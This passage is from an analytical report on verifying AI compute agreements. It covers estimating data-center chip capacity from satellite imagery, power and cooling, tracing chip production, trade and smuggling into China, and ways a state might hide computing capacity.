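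The worst published mistake came from misidentifying cooling equipment. At Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin, Epoch AI mistook air-cooled condensers for evaporative cooling towers and arrived at an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts. The analysts noticed the mistake because that figure was unrealistic for a building of that size. They might have missed a mistake that produced a believable number.

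The standard Amazon data center has no obvious fans outside to count, but it can house tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips give off more heat in less space. But cooling designs are still changing. *We Visited China's Stargate in Inner Mongolia* (Tan, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues, 2026) describes a campus in Ulanqab, planned for up to 800 megawatts, that uses no central chillers. A model fitted to existing equipment may need new data to work on such a site.

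### From power to chips

To turn power into a number of chips, an analyst divides IT power by the power that each chip needs, including its share of the processors, memory and networking around it. For chips other than Nvidia's, Epoch AI multiplies the chip's rated power by 1.74 to cover the rest. One megawatt could then run

1,000,000 ÷ (1,000 × 1.74) ≈ 575

chips rated at 1,000 watts. If each of these does the work of two H100s, the megawatt supports 1,150 H100-equivalents, and if each does the work of four, it supports 2,300. The comparison uses peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, the low-precision format that most of the largest training runs are thought to use.

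The type of chip is therefore decisive, but it can't be seen from outside. Sometimes the owner discloses it. Otherwise, Epoch AI uses separate estimates of chip sales and ownership to work out which chips the owner was acquiring about three months before the building opened, and assumes the building holds those.

In September 2026, Epoch AI put the Omaha site at 199,000 H100-equivalents and 237 megawatts of IT power, or about 840 per megawatt. For the third quarter of 2028 it projects 904,000 at 395 megawatts, about 2,290 per megawatt. Someone who watched only the power would see growth of two thirds, while computing capacity had grown four and a half times. The figures for individual buildings differ even more:

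| Omaha building | Opening date (estimated) | IT power | H100-equivalents | Per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 2024 | 79 MW | 40,000 | 510 |
| 2 | November 2024 | 79 MW | 48,000 | 610 |
| 3 | June 2026 | 79 MW | 111,000 | 1,410 |
| 4 | January 2028 | 79 MW | 304,000 | 3,850 |
| 5 | July 2028 | 79 MW | 401,000 | 5,080 |

The first and last buildings would draw the same power, but the last would have ten times the capacity. Much of this increase would come from ordinary progress in chip efficiency. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) estimates that chip performance per watt improves by a factor of about 1.6 a year, which compounds to roughly 7.5 over the four years and three months between the two openings.

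The rows in the table are based on very different evidence. Images showed the first two buildings complete, with their cooling in place. In mid-May 2026 the third was almost finished, and Epoch AI assumed it would be running by the end of June. More than half of the September total comes from this building, which no image had shown in operation. The sites for buildings 4 and 5 were still empty in May. Their dates are based on the assumption that Google will build at about its previous pace, and their capacity on the assumption that it will fill them with the newest chips it can get.

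Google could also put new chips into an old building. If they used the same power and cooling, the building might look almost the same from outside while its computing capacity rose several times over.

Estimating a data center's computing capacity from its power use requires a figure for capacity per megawatt, much as estimating the yields of Soviet nuclear tests required a correction for geology. The capacity figure is more troublesome because it changes from year to year, unlike the geology of the test site in Kazakhstan.

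### Movement, heat and electricity

A finished building can go unused for months while workers install the computers. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026), four of the Texas site's buildings had roofs in March 2026 and the substation looked complete, but there was no confirmation that the buildings were running. When Epoch AI lacks direct evidence, it assumes a delay, often three months from the end of construction.

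Ordinary images do contain some direct evidence that a data center is operating, though they don't show how heavily its computers are being used. Water vapour may hang over a cooling tower. A spinning fan leaves coloured ghosts because the satellite records each colour at a slightly different moment. Epoch AI's *Meta Eagle Mountain* treats such ghosts and the cars parked at the entrances as strong evidence that two buildings were operating.

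Thermal images should help because they record heat directly. In December 2025 the British company SatVu released an image of a site in Rockdale, Texas, that shows the heat from its cooling systems and substations (SatVu, 2025). Each pixel covers 3.5 metres, so one of the fans at Omaha would take up a pixel or two. SatVu launched a second satellite, HotSat-2, in March 2026, and SatNews' *SatVu Initiates Commercial Operations for HotSat-2 Thermal Satellite* (2026) reports that it entered commercial service in June. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* advertises that the company can tell investors when a data center goes live. This sales claim is plausible, but the Federation of American Scientists still treats thermal imaging of data centers as a subject for future research.

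The Rockdale picture also shows that heat can mislead, because the site is a bitcoin mine and nothing in its heat distinguishes mining machines from AI chips. The mine uses 700 megawatts, according to *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center*, about three times the IT power of Google's site in Omaha.

SynMax, another monitoring company, claimed that drone pictures of warm cooling equipment at Abilene gave "definitive evidence of live AI workloads" on a particular model of Nvidia chip. The pictures are good evidence that the cooling equipment was running, but SynMax must have inferred the AI workloads and the chip model from what it already knew about the site.

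Repeated thermal images might identify a data center better than single ones. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a data center may stay at nearly the same temperature all day because its chips run constantly. This could help distinguish it from a factory that works in shifts, though less reliably from a bitcoin mine. Thermal imaging also depends on the heat going into the air. Wasil and colleagues point out that an owner could pump the heat into a large body of water instead. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines the extreme case of a data center on the seabed.

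Electricity data would show how much power a site has actually used over time, which cooling equipment cannot show. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight sets of proposals for controlling AI hardware. Five include power monitoring and six include satellites. Wasil and colleagues think a good measurement of a site's energy use could give a reasonable estimate of how many operations its chips performed, but that coarse measurements may catch only large violations.

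The changing mix of chips causes trouble here too. Suppose that a training run takes 10²⁶ operations and that each H100-equivalent manages 40 percent of 10¹⁵ operations a second. The chips at Omaha in September 2026 would need

10²⁶ ÷ (199,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) ≈ 1.26 million seconds,

or about 14.5 days. At 237 megawatts, that takes some 83 gigawatt-hours. With the mix of chips that Epoch projects for 2028, the same run would take a little over three days and about 30 gigawatt-hours. An inspector who knew the energy but not the chips could be wrong by a factor of nearly three about how much training had taken place. Nor does the energy show that the chips were training anything, since they might have been answering users' questions. Scher and Thiergart think it would probably be difficult to tell such activities apart by power consumption if the owner were a government trying to deceive.

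Scher and Thiergart see a more modest use for electricity data in checking declarations. If a party declares which chips a data center holds, the other can calculate how much power they should draw and compare that with the actual figure. By their numbers, 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts. If a site that declared 100,000 drew 160 megawatts, the excess could come from 23,000 undeclared H100s, but it could equally come from a few halls of ordinary servers. They warn that the comparison becomes difficult when a site mixes old chips with new ones, or AI chips with others. Omaha has four types of AI chips, counting only Google's own.

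A foreign government would also have to obtain the electricity data. The figures for Memphis came from the utility's public statements. A less open country might publish no such figures, and an on-site plant could supply power without using the grid, though satellite images might show the plant.

### Huawei's data center at Horinger

Epoch AI's November 2026 study, *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), examines one of China's largest AI data centers, which the chip developer Huawei owns at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. It shows what the method can do where American-style permits and disclosures are scarce. The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings, which an estimate from floor area would have treated alike.

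Cooling towers crowd the roofs in the South and West zones. In the North zone, one building has only three towers and a few small chillers, and the analysts could see no cooling equipment at the building next to it. Modern AI servers tend to be more than ten times as power-dense as the industry average, so Cottier and Bye concluded that the North zone was unlikely to hold powerful AI chips and excluded it.

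At Horinger, the difference in cooling was large enough to distinguish AI data centers from others convincingly, although Epoch AI could not look inside to confirm it. Scher and Thiergart had thought satellites were unlikely to make this distinction. A campus with AI and ordinary servers in the same building would be much harder to classify.

The model's estimate for the four buildings with dense cooling was 286 megawatts of IT power. Three of them showed signs of operation, including coloured ghosting around the fans and what looked like vapour above at least one tower. The fourth showed no such signs, but it had passed a completion filing in September, according to a local government notice, and Cottier and Bye expected it to open by December.

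Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* nevertheless credits the site with only 170 megawatts in November, rising to 216 when the fourth building opens. The main reason for the lower figure is a report that only about 76 percent of the racks in the Horinger area were occupied, because

286 × 0.76 ≈ 217.

The correction cuts the estimated capacity by almost a quarter. It comes from a local report, because satellite images of a roof cannot show whether the racks below are empty.

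Cottier and Bye estimated the chips at Horinger from Huawei's sales, assuming a four-month lag between sale and use. They arrived at about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips, each equivalent to 0.76 of an H100, and 8,000 of the older 910B. The total is 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. As a check, they compared the result with Huawei's sales and found that Horinger would account for 11 percent of all 910C chips, which seemed plausible. Because the estimate already relied on the sales figures, this check can rule out an absurd answer but little else.

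Huawei has not published a total to check this estimate against, so the study is better evidence that the method can be applied in China than that it gives the right number there. The estimate is still precise enough to show that Horinger is much smaller than the world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Colossus 2 has about 14 times Horinger's estimated capacity, and even at the top of the confidence interval, Horinger would have only about an eighth of Colossus 2's capacity. But if a treaty allowed no more than 100,000 H100-equivalents at one site, the limit would fall inside the interval, and the United States could not tell from this evidence whether China was complying.

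The result also depends on knowing that the chips are Chinese. Horinger has about 480 H100-equivalents per megawatt, while the Abilene site, which uses American chips, had about 1,210 in March 2026. An analyst who assumed Horinger used American chips would have overestimated its capacity by a factor of about 2.5.

Ownership can be uncertain too. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* covers another site in Inner Mongolia, with an estimated 123,000 H100-equivalents at 221 megawatts. It lists the technology company ByteDance as the probable owner and user of the chips, but marks both as speculative. This uncertainty would matter less to a treaty partner than to an investor, because a government could ask China about any site on Chinese territory, whoever was renting it.

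### What state satellites might add

All these results come from a fairly small number of commercial images. Epoch AI lists seven high-resolution images of Horinger over almost three years of construction. An intelligence agency could photograph an important site far more often, so it could date the start of operations more precisely and would have a better chance of a clear view in a cloudy region.

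Frequent pictures would be especially useful before the roof goes on. The Federation of American Scientists notes that the exposed floor of a data hall may show how many rows of racks the owner plans to install. Wasil and colleagues suggest that sub-metre images could show computing equipment being moved into a site. Neither Epoch AI nor the Federation of American Scientists has demonstrated this with commercial images, and catching a delivery that lasts a few hours would take some luck.

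Scher and Thiergart rate visual and infrared satellites as highly feasible ways for intelligence services to look for data centers, and think either could be ready in less than a year. They assume political will on the scale of the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, and say they have low confidence in most such estimates. The "highly feasible" rating means that there is no major technical obstacle. It doesn't measure how many data centers intelligence services would find with the satellites, or how often they would mistake something else for one. The American and Chinese governments may know these figures, but they have published no comparable trials.

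Better cameras would not reveal which chips are inside a data center, and not knowing this is the largest source of error in the chain. Governments might identify the chips from intercepted communications, informants or purchase records. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), satellite and infrared images would probably be most helpful when combined with inspections of suspect sites. Scher and Thiergart would also watch data centers, but would rely mainly on tracking chips from the few factories that make them.

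## What can chip production and trade reveal?

A government that cannot see which chips a data center holds may still be able to count them before they arrive. Almost all advanced AI chips pass through a few companies that make their parts, and records from manufacturers, customs offices and banks give some idea of how many a country has received. Counting chips also helps with a problem that Scher and Thiergart foresee for satellites, which is that a large training run may not need one conspicuous building because developers are learning to spread runs over many sites.

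### A narrow supply chain

An advanced AI chip combines a logic die, the piece of silicon that does the arithmetic, with stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that supply it with data. A process called advanced packaging joins them on a common base. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 percent of the world's most advanced logic chips. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 four American chip designers, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, used more than 90 percent of all HBM and of TSMC's CoWoS packaging.

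The same four companies used only about 12 percent of advanced logic production, because phones and ordinary computers need these dies too. Memory and packaging are therefore better to watch. If a factory shifted one more percentage point of its logic output to AI, it would make about a twelfth more AI dies with no visible change in its total output.

But manufacturers can design around a scarce part. Huawei reportedly planned to ship 750,000 of its Ascend 950PR chips in 2026, half of the output that Epoch AI expects from the company. This chip probably uses memory that is slower but more plentiful than HBM, which makes it less suitable for some AI work. An intelligence agency that estimated Huawei's production from HBM alone would miss all of these chips.

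### Adding up the chips

If analysts know a country's supply, they can subtract the chips they have found:

unaccounted for = made + imported − exported − retired − located.

Suppose that a country's supply, after exports and retirements, comes to 1,000,000 chips and that analysts have located 850,000. Each figure has an independent error of 10 percent, meaning one standard deviation. The remainder is 150,000, and its error is

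√(100,000² + 85,000²) ≈ 131,000.

This gap is weak evidence of a hidden stock. If the country had hidden nothing, errors of this size would still produce a gap of 150,000 or more about one time in eight. For the gap to be twice its error, both original errors would have to fall below about 6 percent. The possible violations are also small compared with the uncertainty. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* is concerned with the use of thousands of chips for several months, and an error of 131,000 chips is as large as dozens of clusters that size.

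Delays add to the difficulty. Epoch AI found that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. At that rate, the share of all capacity that companies sold within the last three months is

1 − 2.5^(−0.25) ≈ 0.20.

If chips take three months to go from sale to operation, a fifth of the supply may be in crates, warehouses and unfinished data halls for ordinary reasons. That would be more than the gap in the example. An agreement could require the parties to declare chips in storage, but someone would have to check those declarations too.

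Rapid growth makes chip retirements less of a problem, because old chips are a small part of total capacity. Retirements would matter more if growth slowed. An owner could also report working chips as scrap and keep or sell them, so *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes verified decommissioning, similar to the controlled disposal of chemical or nuclear materials.

The two errors may not be independent. Epoch AI estimated the number of chips at Huawei's Horinger site largely from Huawei's sales. An analyst who overestimates those sales will overestimate both the supply and the chips located, so the gap between them may look reassuringly small.

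Ordinary mistakes in estimating who owns chips can be as large as the amounts smuggled. In April 2026 Epoch AI corrected its estimates of who owns the world's Nvidia chips, because it had not subtracted the cloud company Oracle's share from a category called "Other". The mistake had added about a million H100-equivalents, or 5 percent of the estimated world total. That is more than Epoch's central estimate of all the computing capacity ever smuggled into China.

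### Company accounts and supplier data

Anyone can read the accounts of a listed company. Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's output by splitting its revenue among chip types, using remarks from its earnings reports, and then dividing each type's revenue by its price. Nvidia's revenue from computing hardware for data centers was $102.3 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025. At an average of $30,000 a chip, that would be 3.4 million chips, and at $25,000 it would be 4.1 million. A fairly small error in the average price changes the count by about 700,000 chips.

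The same approach works for parts. Epoch AI divides TSMC's revenue by estimated prices for silicon wafers to estimate how many it sells. TSMC does not publish its packaging capacity, so those figures come from industry analysts. Huawei is not a listed company, so outsiders have to estimate its output from reports about its suppliers and plans.

A government can go further and require companies in its jurisdiction to hand over sales records. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft agreement, relies mainly on these records. National authorities would compare several years of sales with the clusters that owners declare. The United States could obtain Nvidia's records without China's consent, but China could not do the same.

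Nvidia's records show a real gap like the one in the illustration. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) cites press reports that Nvidia catalogued servers containing the equivalent of about 86,000 chips at Megaspeed's sites. This leaves some 50,000 unaccounted for. The import and server figures are probably much better than any estimate a government could make for a whole country, yet nobody has shown publicly where the missing chips went. Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none reached China.

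Sales records also stop showing where chips are after a few transactions. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, explain that Nvidia sells to some customers directly but reaches many others through server builders, a few large distributors and many more small resellers. Tracing a chip after a foreign company has bought it may require that company's records and perhaps a visit, which is impractical without help from the company's government. Avellar and Grunewald consider document checks useful mainly against buyers of low or moderate sophistication.

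### Customs records

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. American exporters must file the details of each shipment electronically. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces the controls, can see these filings, as can the customs and census agencies, but the public cannot.

Any government can compare two countries' published records of the same trade for signs of smuggling. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* notes that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The difference is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

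Smuggled goods appear in China's official statistics, probably because the trade breaks American law but not Chinese law, so importers have little reason to lie at the Chinese border. This would change if an AI agreement limited China's own stock of chips. Importers would then need to deceive foreign governments too, and Beijing might help by altering or withholding the figures.

AI chips are also hard to identify in trade statistics. Most countries publish figures only for six-digit product codes, and the Federal Reserve (2026) warns that these codes group AI goods with others, so some of the unexplained servers from Malaysia may have been ordinary ones.

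Wasil and colleagues suggest looking for sudden surges in imports that exceed the needs of a country's known data centers. Malaysia had such a surge in 2025. TrendForce's *Malaysia's April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025) cites Taiwanese government data showing that Malaysia imported $6.45 billion of graphics processors in the first four months of the year, compared with $4.88 billion in all of 2024. The figures raised suspicion that Malaysia was passing chips on to China. But Malaysia was also building data centers very quickly. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, said in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* that the country had added around three gigawatts of capacity in a few years. The surge alone could not show how many of the chips had stayed in Malaysia.

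Smugglers can also lie on customs forms. In June 2026 Malaysian customs officers at Kuala Lumpur's main airport opened 72 servers that the paperwork described as computer parts and found AI chips worth about $13 million, according to The Next Web's *Malaysia intercepts $13M AI chip shipment bound for re-export* (2026). Only Malaysia could have made that search. The United States had asked the Malaysian government the year before to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips, according to Malaysia's trade minister (Fortune, 2025). Collecting this kind of evidence requires the transit country's cooperation but not China's consent.

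Private researchers have found some smuggling routes in open records. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit in Washington, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million in all, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China. It also found 56 restricted chips in the procurement records of Chinese universities and research institutes. These are good individual leads that a government could ask about without revealing a secret source, but they amount to a tiny fraction of the trade that other evidence suggests.

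### Payments and prosecutions

Wasil and colleagues also propose that banks flag large or unusual purchases of AI hardware. They point out that American banks already report suspicious transactions to the Treasury's financial crimes unit. In the early 2010s, one such report led to the discovery of an international bribery scheme and the seizure of more than $100 million. This precedent is encouraging, but it concerns bribery, and the bank was reporting to its own regulator. A foreign government is much less likely to see a payment between two Chinese companies through a Chinese bank. Buyers can also hide behind shell companies.

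Payment records have been most useful once investigators had a suspect. In August 2025 American prosecutors charged two people in California with sending Nvidia chips to China through Singapore and Malaysia over almost three years. *5G CATS* (2026), a paper that proposes a way for chips to report unauthorised moves, notes that investigators in such cases reconstructed the diversion from shipping and payment records months or years later. This is slow by the standards of arms control, where monitoring was meant to detect a violation in time to respond.

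More cases followed in 2026. In the largest, prosecutors charged three people connected to Super Micro, an American server maker, with conspiring to divert servers worth $2.5 billion, according to FDD (2026), a Washington think tank. One of the three was a founder of the company. Avellar and Grunewald report that the conspirators allegedly fooled inspectors by setting up dummy servers with manufacturers' labels and serial-number stickers in place of the real servers, which had already gone to China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm. In August, Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people in a case involving 130 advanced servers and called a senior Nvidia manager the central figure, as China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026) reports. In October, the owner of a Californian server business was arrested over exports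 worth more than $300 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026).

Prosecutors can use search warrants and plea deals to learn exact quantities and dates, and can publish much of what they find. But they need jurisdiction over someone in the supply chain. American or Taiwanese prosecutors would have nobody to arrest if a violation took place entirely inside China with Chinese chips.

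### How many chips reached China?

Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought AI chips equivalent to 660,000 Nvidia H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of China's AI computing capacity.

To reach this figure, Epoch AI first added up the chips that indictments and press reports described as diverted or missing, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. Super Micro and Megaspeed account for about nine tenths of that total. Epoch then reduced the total because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have arrived, and increased it to allow for undetected smuggling.

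The second adjustment matters most. Suppose half of the alleged 300,000 reached China. The true total would be about 190,000 if investigators and journalists detected 80 percent of all smuggling, and 1.5 million if they detected 10 percent. Epoch AI considers both rates possible. Its median of 25 percent draws on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may not resemble those for chip smuggling.

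The other method multiplies the number of black-market sellers inside China by the number of chips each one sells. It follows earlier work by the Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank. In 2025 the center's researchers found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces (CNAS, 2025). The stocks sellers claimed to have implied a total of around 100,000 H100s, but the researchers called the data patchy and probably unreliable.

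Epoch AI's first method gives a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents and the second 700,000. Their agreement is only mildly reassuring, because both ranges are so wide that they would overlap even if one method were badly wrong. The newsletter ChinaTalk has published a further estimate, and Epoch AI compares all three, with 90 percent intervals in parentheses:

| Estimate | Period | Chips | H100-equivalents |
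|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| ChinaTalk | To end of 2025 | 378,000 (191,000–1.0 million) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | To end of 2025 | 466,000 (211,000–1.1 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

Epoch AI's total is 23 percent higher than ChinaTalk's in chips but 47 percent higher in computing capacity. The gap in capacity is larger because Epoch AI assumes that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were from Nvidia's newer and faster Blackwell generation, while ChinaTalk assumes that more were older H100s. Press reports and the Super Micro indictment give some support to Epoch AI's assumption. The three estimates are not fully independent, because ChinaTalk projected its 2025 figure from the CNAS estimate for 2024 and Epoch AI borrowed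 part of the CNAS model.

The chip supply is therefore uncertain even before anyone looks for data centers. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had obtained about 1.2 million H100-equivalents legally or from its own factories by the end of 2025. Even if that figure is exactly right, adding smuggled chips gives a total of anywhere from 1.5 to 2.8 million. In *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, ChinaTalk's analyst hoped that the US government secretly had a credible estimate of its own.

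Legal sales would be much easier to count than smuggled chips. In January 2026 the United States began to consider licences for exports of Nvidia's H200 chip to China, and the Institute for Progress' *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) calculates that the new rule could permit up to a million chips. China's stock would grow, but Washington would know from the licences how many chips had gone there and to whom. If legal sales replaced smuggling, the American estimate of China's stock might become more accurate.

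### Huawei's production

Foreign customs records don't cover the chips that China makes itself. Huawei is the leading Chinese chip designer, and The Decoder reports SemiAnalysis's estimates that it shipped about 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024 and would ship 805,000 in 2025. Epoch AI also puts the 2025 figure at 800,000. Its median estimate for 2026 is 1.5 million chips, equal in computing capacity to 880,000 H100s. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's confidence intervals, Huawei would produce at most 6 percent as much computing capacity as Nvidia.

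Epoch AI built up the 2026 figure from the memory available for each type of chip:

- 750,000 950PRs with the slower memory;
- 430,000 older 910Cs with foreign HBM that Huawei had stockpiled or smuggled;
- 240,000 950DTs with Chinese HBM;
- 80,000 950DTs with smuggled HBM.

The total matches a *Wall Street Journal* report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million. The match is weaker confirmation than it seems, because half of Epoch AI's total also comes from a press report of Huawei's plans.

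Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make as many as 1.6 million dies in 2026, including enough for about 600,000 of its 910C chips, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026*. Each chip in Epoch AI's estimate contains two logic dies, so 1.6 million dies would be enough for only 800,000 chips, while 1.5 million chips would need 3 million dies. Huawei may have raised its plans after the report, or it may have had more dies in stock than Bloomberg's sources counted.

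The Hudson Institute cites a much lower estimate from the Institute for Progress, of 62,000 to 160,000 B300-equivalents in 2026. An Nvidia B300 is roughly two and a half times as fast as an H100 in 8-bit arithmetic, so this would be about 155,000 to 400,000 H100-equivalents. Even the top of that range is less than half of Epoch AI's median. Part of the difference may come from the choice of unit. In 8-bit arithmetic, the Ascend 950 is about half as fast as an H100 and a fifth as fast as a B300, but it is only about a seventh as fast as a B300 in the 4-bit arithmetic that newer chips are optimised for. A treaty that sets a limit would therefore have to specify which arithmetic to use when comparing chips.

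All of these estimates would have been too low if analysts had assumed that Huawei could use only parts from Chinese factories. A teardown of a 910C showed that TSMC had made the logic dies and that the memory came from South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix. American controls were supposed to keep such parts from Huawei, so the teardown revealed a supply route that Huawei had not disclosed. SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei had stockpiled more than 2.9 million TSMC-made dies.

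Anyone who obtains a chip can do such a teardown without the consent of the company or government that made it. The teardown is good evidence of where that chip's parts came from and would be hard to explain away at a commission. But one chip cannot show how many others exist, and the figure of 2.9 million comes from SemiAnalysis's wider research. A teardown also reflects past supply. In September 2025 SemiAnalysis expected the stock of TSMC dies to run out within nine months, after which Huawei would depend on the Chinese manufacturer SMIC.

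### Chips in one country, users in another

Even a perfect count of the chips in China would not show how much computing capacity Chinese companies can use. Lennart Heim, a researcher at RAND, pointed out in ChinaTalk's discussion that AI chips, unlike missiles, can be used over the internet from anywhere. Patel added that the Chinese technology company ByteDance was among the largest customers of Oracle's and Google's clouds, and that ByteDance and other Chinese companies were responsible for much of the construction in Malaysia.

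American export controls generally allow renting chips abroad, with some restrictions on users and purposes, and Epoch AI leaves such rentals out of its smuggling estimate. Renting is also common outside China. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that most leading AI developers do not own the chips they use. Epoch therefore began estimating chip users separately from owners in September 2026, starting with five of the largest developers (*Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, 2026).

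In March 2025 Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of data to build AI models on Nvidia chips in local data centers, and planned to take the finished models home. Fortune (2025), citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported this and said Malaysia was looking into it. No chips crossed the Chinese border, so Chinese customs would have had nothing to record. Because the engineers carried the data by hand, an agency watching internet traffic could also have missed the transfer. The name on the contract revealed little about who was using the chips. According to Tom's Hardware, the engineers' company had earlier signed through a subsidiary in Singapore, and when Singapore tightened its controls, the Malaysian data center asked it to register a company in Malaysia instead.

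Ownership can be just as misleading. A CBS News investigation in November 2026 found that some American companies with Chinese owners had acquired advanced chips and then leased or sold them to firms in Southeast Asia, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026). Classifying chips by the first buyer's country would make these American, and classifying them by location would make those that had moved Southeast Asian, but neither method would show whether the final user was Chinese.

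The best evidence of who uses rented chips is the cloud provider's records. Washington could demand them from Oracle or Google, but for a Malaysian provider it would need Malaysia's help or a source inside the company. Avellar and Grunewald propose audits of the capacity that cloud companies supply to each customer, and describe these audits as new and relatively invasive. An AI agreement would first have to settle whether its limits applied to chips on a party's territory or to chips its companies used. If the limits covered only chips on a party's territory, a Chinese company could train a model in Malaysia without China breaking the agreement.

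## What could a party to an AI agreement still hide?

A party could train a forbidden model in an undeclared data center or in one the other party already knew about. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* divides the problem of hidden computing into these two cases. To rule out both, a government has to establish that its partner has no large undeclared clusters of AI chips and that nobody ran large unreported jobs on the declared ones. The paper counts thousands of chips under one owner's control as a large cluster, even if they are scattered across many buildings.

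A party that wants to cheat needs only one method that is likely to escape detection. Suppose a government had a 90 percent chance of finding an undeclared data center but only a 20 percent chance of noticing the misuse of a declared one. Its partner would presumably misuse a declared one, so the 90 percent chance would be of little help. The partner might also do half of a forbidden job at a hidden site and half at a declared one, so that neither half was large enough to arouse suspicion. To guard against this, the paper suggests checking each site for jobs half the size of the overall limit.

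### Hidden buildings and their cooling

*How to Catch a GPU* gives the most detailed published estimates of what a search could find, based on how a data center's appearance changes with its size. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents gives off about 10 megawatts of heat and needs an array of cooling towers or a large water-cooled plant, yet the computers fit into a building of about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3 percent of smaller ones, so an array of towers beside a small building would look odd.

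Smaller data centers blend in much better:

| H100-equivalents | Heat | Typical cooling | Chance of finding it from outside, if nobody hides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled plant | Good |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, as on hospitals and hotels | Much lower |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units on a 12-metre container | Practically none |

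The 10-megawatt dividing line comes mainly from one test. Joshua Clymer's program for identifying data centers recognised every one in his sample above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones, the largest of which had a capacity of 3.2 megawatts. Four is a tiny sample, and there were no data centers between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the method's real limit could be well below 10. *How to Catch a GPU* acknowledges that it relies on a single open study and that intelligence agencies may do better.

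*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* gives the same size, suggesting that intelligence services could probably locate data centers down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents. This estimate is a judgement, not the result of a trial. The draft also treats a secret project with undeclared chips as a significant challenge, which suggests limited confidence in finding one this way.

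An owner who actively hides a site is more likely to avoid detection. *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that nobody could then rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though 100,000 would be difficult to conceal. Saying that nobody could rule out such sites is a weak claim, because it would still be true if agencies found 95 percent of them. The paper gives no detection rate for concealed sites and describes the subject as under-investigated.

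False alarms are another difficulty. If a country has a million medium-sized commercial and industrial buildings, and a search wrongly flags 1 percent of them, analysts would have to rule out 10,000 buildings to find a handful of hidden data centers. They could shorten the list with other evidence, such as electricity records, but many other facilities also use a lot of power. *How to Catch a GPU* cites an estimate that the world has between 335 and 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts, which is probably an undercount. Smelters, chip factories, paper mills, chemical plants and bitcoin mines also draw power around the clock. The US government has identified 137 bitcoin mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts, an average of 75 megawatts each.

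A government could hide AI chips in a factory that already has a heavy power supply, such as a steelworks. It would need no new transmission line, and the electricity bill might hardly change. But it would lose the steel output and have to install different cooling. Lorries and trains would stop bringing in ore and scrap, and thermal images would no longer show the intense heat of the furnaces. The disguise would probably work better against an analyst seeing the site for the first time than against an agency with ten years of pictures of it.

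### Underground sites

Putting the computers underground hides the building, but the heat still has to come out. By Scher and Thiergart's figures, 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts. If water carries the heat away and warms by 10 degrees Celsius in the process, the site needs a flow of

130,000,000 watts ÷ (4,186 × 10) ≈ 3,100 kilograms a second,

where 4,186 is the energy in joules that warms a kilogram of water by one degree. That is about three cubic metres a second, as much as a small river. A site a tenth as large would need a tenth of the flow, which is easier to hide near a port or a power station that already discharges warm water.

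Excavation leaves traces, as digging missile silos did in the 1970s. Workers have to remove and dump the rock, and they need roads, ventilation shafts and a power line. Using an old mine or an existing military tunnel would avoid much of the digging, but the site would still need cables and cooling. Even if a satellite recorded all of the work, the pictures might show little more than underground construction, which governments also carry out for command posts, ammunition stores and shelters.

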